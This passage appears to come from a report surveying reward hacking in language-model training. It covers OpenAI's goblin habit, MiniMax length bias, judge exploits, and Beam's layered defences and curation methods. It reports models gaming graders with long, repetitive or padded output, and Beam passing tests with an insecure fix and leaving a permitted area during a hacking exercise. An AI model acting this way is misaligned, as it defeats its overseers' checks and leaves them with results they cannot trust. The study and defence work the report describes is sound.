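The next habit that OpenAI traced to a reward was harmless, and a sycophancy test would not have found it. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI looked for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times in the model's answers asked colleagues to include those words in the search. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time.

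The habit became more obvious with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found a source. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, the reward for this personality tended to score answers with creature words higher than answers to the same problem without them. This is better evidence than OpenAI gave for the cause of the sycophancy, because here OpenAI compared scores directly.

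OpenAI applied the reward only when training the Nerdy personality, yet creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without that personality. This may be partly because developers reuse a model's answers as examples for later training, so a rewarded habit can enter the data and outlast the reward. In March 2026, OpenAI retired the personality. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy personality. As a stopgap, OpenAI gave Codex, its coding agent, an instruction against mentioning certain creatures unless they are clearly relevant. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes the list, which includes goblins and pigeons.

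This is the delayed repair that Bishop and Bloomfield considered. The delay matters more here than in most software, because correcting the reward does not correct the models and data it has already influenced. OpenAI's account ends with GPT-5.5, so it doesn't show whether the filter worked in later models.

*MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes a reward model that gave longer answers higher scores regardless of the quality of their reasoning. Before training its policy, the Chinese company MiniMax varied the lengths in the reward model's training data, added adversarial examples and refined the architecture, but the bias still frequently affected reinforcement learning. The company therefore monitored the policy during training and recalibrated the reward model whenever answers grew longer without better results. It also clipped and normalised rewards to limit the effect of extreme scores. MiniMax's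 experience fits Lamparth and colleagues' argument that a reward model can pass an audit and still mislead a policy, although the company gives no figures for either the initial fixes or the adjustments during training.

In two smaller projects, new exploits appeared after earlier ones were fixed. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model to critique answers and rewarded it for covering the points in human critiques. The model learned to write too many critiques. The researchers switched to a measure that also penalized irrelevant points, but late in a longer run the model began to repeat identical critiques. They then instructed the judge to check for repetition first. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), policies exploited a small language-model judge with long replies, needless questions and verbatim repetition. Better filters and a reward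 based on length stopped some of the simpler exploits but introduced others. All the exploits were less effective against a much stronger judge, which the researchers had not used in training because of its cost.

Training on one task can also make a patch necessary on another. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that Reflection trained its Beam model on tasks in which a simulated user withheld information, so the model had to ask for it. The model then began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. Reflection added one penalty for unnecessary content, such as these questions, and another for withheld content, such as asking for clarification instead of answering. Pairing the two makes overcorrection less likely, since the policy can't avoid the first penalty just by leaving things out. Reflection set the strength of each penalty according to how often the penalty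 agreed with human labels.

| Reported | Model | Habit | How developers noticed | Patch | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–May 2025 | GPT-4o | Flattery | Use after release | Earlier version restored, tests added | Not reported |
| June 2025 | MiniMax-M1 | Long answers | Monitoring during training | Repeated recalibration | No figures |
| January 2026 | Critique writer | Too many critiques | Worse benchmark results | New measure of overlap | Repeated critiques, then another patch |
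| January 2026 | Dialogue simulator | Long, repetitive replies | Observation during training | Filters and a length reward | Other exploits |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 | Goblins | Complaints from users and staff | Reward removed, data filtered | Returned in GPT-5.5, already in training |
| November 2026 | Beam | Needless questions | Behaviour in other tasks | Two opposing penalties | Became less frequent |

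In three of the six cases, the original behavior returned or a new exploit appeared. Six incidents that developers chose to publish are not enough to estimate how often patches fail.

### Several layers of checks in Beam

Reflection built Beam mainly for coding and other work with software tools. It selected nearly a million training tasks from a pool of several million. Its published defences work at several stages and mostly concern coding tasks, where a program tests the result and the faults are gaps in those tests rather than learned preferences.

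1. Before training, language-model judges check whether the tests match the instructions. Agents also try to pass the tests with incomplete solutions. For tasks that use a command line, an attacker with a list of known exploits tries to earn full reward without doing the work, and Reflection discards every task on which it succeeds.
2. During training, the policy works in one environment and a program grades its solution in another, so the policy can't tamper with the grader. Reflection also deletes later versions of the code that might reveal the answer.
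3. When a solution passes, another judge reads it for signs of an exploit and can reduce its reward to zero.
4. Further judges compare groups of attempts to find suspicious successes and broken tasks. Engineers use the results to repair or remove tasks.

Reflection adopted a separate environment for its synthetic command-line tasks after finding that a shared one was generally not robust to reward hacking. The separation blocks a whole class of exploits, much as freezing JavaScript prototypes did in Firefox.

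Reflection reports that its pool of tasks shrank as it removed those with newly observed exploits, and that it "converged" on the best set possible. It doesn't say how many exploits it found per round, so nobody can check this claim against a discovery curve. But the claim is more plausible here than for a preference reward model. Removing one coding task doesn't change how the others are graded, so it creates no new faults in them. Developers with millions of tasks can also discard some and still have plenty, though the policy may then get less practice at work that is hard to test. They can't discard the affected prompts with a reward model for conversation, because one bias can affect its scores on almost every prompt.

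After Beam was trained, the security company Gray Swan gave it tasks that it could complete honestly or by breaking a stated rule. In 6 of 44 attempts, Beam used an insecure fix that passed the tests. In a hacking exercise, it never left the permitted area when it could succeed there, but it left in four of five attempts when it could not. With only five attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 99%. The results show that Beam still takes shortcuts in new situations, but they don't establish that its training tasks still contained faults.

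Reflection used similar layers for office work such as reports and spreadsheets, which a judge grades against a rubric. One useful check is to have one judge decide whether a document satisfies the rubric and another decide whether it achieves the task's purpose. If they disagree, this can reveal a faulty rubric without anyone having to list biases, unless both judges make the same mistake.

For open-ended conversation, Reflection still relied on a learned judge of preferences, with a length penalty to offset its bias toward long answers. Every two weeks, people labelled pairs of answers from the latest models on 200 to 300 prompts, with five people judging each pair. The first version of the training recipe improved the policy, but training then collapsed as the policy exploited the reward. The second version used stronger judges and better reference answers, but improvement levelled off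 early. After Reflection fixed several exploits, the third version kept improving the policy until training ended.

This is the most encouraging public example of repeated repair on a large model, and it meets the definition of optimisation convergence for at least one training budget. Reflection's automated evaluation predicted that people would prefer Beam to a rival model in 56.5% of comparisons, and human raters preferred it in 56.3%. However, the three versions differed in several ways at once, the automated evaluation used the same nine criteria as the reward, and human raters compared Beam with only one rival.

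The labels also showed that people valued thorough coverage most when judging early, weaker versions of the model, and cared more about staying focused when judging later ones. A length penalty of the right strength for an early policy may therefore be wrong for a later one, even if the reward model has not changed.

Reflection also tried to forecast which habits training would strengthen. If a share π of answers shows a habit, its log-odds L, meaning ln(π/(1 − π)), change at a rate of roughly

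dL/dt = 2c · g · π(1 − π)

Here g is the habit's average advantage in reward, in standard deviations, and c is a constant that Reflection estimated from one earlier run. A habit spreads if g is positive and fades if g is negative. A habit that appears in 1% of answers initially changes about 25 times more slowly than one that appears in half of them, which fits the delayed discovery of rare biases in CHERRL.

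Developers can measure π and g from a few dozen groups of answers, then compare possible patches before a full training run. Across 318 runs, a related formula predicted gains in different parts of the reward with a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a simpler method. But the forecasts of bad habits cover only habits that a grader already detects, so they are more useful for testing a patch than for finding the next bias.

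### Curating preferences at scale

Developers can improve all the preference data instead of correcting one bias at a time. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million pairs of answers and selected 26 million of them to train eight reward models. The first stage repeated the same steps in eight rounds.

1. People carefully label a small set of pairs, using search engines and other tools where necessary.
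2. The developers test the current reward model on these pairs.
3. A program retrieves up to eight similar unlabelled pairs for each one that the reward model gets wrong, and fewer for those it gets right with high confidence.
4. Language models label the retrieved pairs, with human-labelled examples as a guide, and the developers train a new reward model on the results.

The process looks for errors without requiring anyone to identify their causes. Human checking helped most. In one test, it raised the average benchmark score by 2.3 points, while filtering by language models alone raised it by 0.1. Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve on the initial model.

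The second stage extended the selection to tens of millions of pairs without further human work. One of its filters keeps a pair without checking it if the reward model already agrees with the original label. This saves a lot of labelling but lets through any bias that the labels and the reward model share.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues conclude from results on RM-Bench that their data produce "more debiased representations of preferences". In that benchmark, style favours the better answer in easy pairs and the worse answer in hard ones.

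| Reward model | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Skywork model, 27B | 88.9% | 42.1% | 46.8 |
| V2, Qwen 0.6B | 90.3% | 54.8% | 35.5 |
| V2, Qwen 8B | 91.9% | 70.1% | 21.8 |
| V2, Llama 8B | 97.0% | 86.5% | 10.5 |

The improvement is large for the best model, but the smallest remains very sensitive to style. RM-Bench also tests only a few kinds of style. Fein and colleagues later found overcorrected length preferences in Skywork models of the same sizes, and Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found ten other biases in a Skywork model. Curation therefore seems to have greatly reduced the biases that RM-Bench measures without removing those nobody was testing for.

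Biases that remain in a popular reward model can spread to others. Liu, Zeng and colleagues report that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or very similar training data. An ensemble of leading reward models may therefore be less diverse than it looks.

### Rewards that a program or rubric can check

Developers increasingly avoid learned preferences when they can check an answer another way. MiniMax started reinforcement learning with tasks that a rule could grade, including 53,000 logic problems and 30,000 programming problems, and gradually added 25,000 general tasks. Reflection trained one version of Beam on coding, mathematics and similar work, and another on conversation and safety. It then trained a single model to imitate both.

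A rule can catch errors that training with a learned reward model leaves uncorrected. *RLAR* (2026) describes three policies that scored zero on GSM8K after training with learned reward models. The instructions required a particular marker before the final answer, but the policies used the format of a different benchmark. Their mathematics may have been correct, but they had not learned from this training to include the marker, which a one-line rule could have checked for. Policies trained with GPT-5 as the judge also wrote answers 30% longer than policies whose rewards came partly from rules.

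Checkable rewards have faults too, but these are more like ordinary software bugs, in that an engineer can often reproduce the exploit and repair one test without affecting others. When Reflection used only a program to check constraints such as length or required words, Beam satisfied them without properly doing what the user had asked. Reflection then required answers to pass a judge as well. For questions with short answers, it limited the answer's length, because the policy could otherwise be rewarded for listing several possibilities if one of them matched.

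Reflection also simplified one reward. To discourage confident mistakes, it had used five reward levels that depended partly on how certain an answer sounded, but the policy learned to exploit how the judge interpreted the wording. The new reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than declining only when the chance of being right exceeds 50%. Hedged answers now count as declining, so the judge still has to recognise them.

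Rubrics make it possible to check work that has no single right answer, but policies exploit them too. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, scores rose sharply on criteria that reward including something, but stayed level or fell on criteria that require correctness or penalise unwanted content.

Tasks such as creative writing, advice and everyday conversation still depend on learned preferences. For these, MiniMax uses a learned judge to compare each answer with a reference answer. It also needs a learned judge for many factual questions, because correct answers can take too many forms for a rule to recognise. In those cases, the judge only has to compare the answer with a known solution. Checkable rewards therefore reduce the number of tasks exposed to preference biases but give little protection against flattery or an overconfident tone in conversation, where the GPT-4o update failed.
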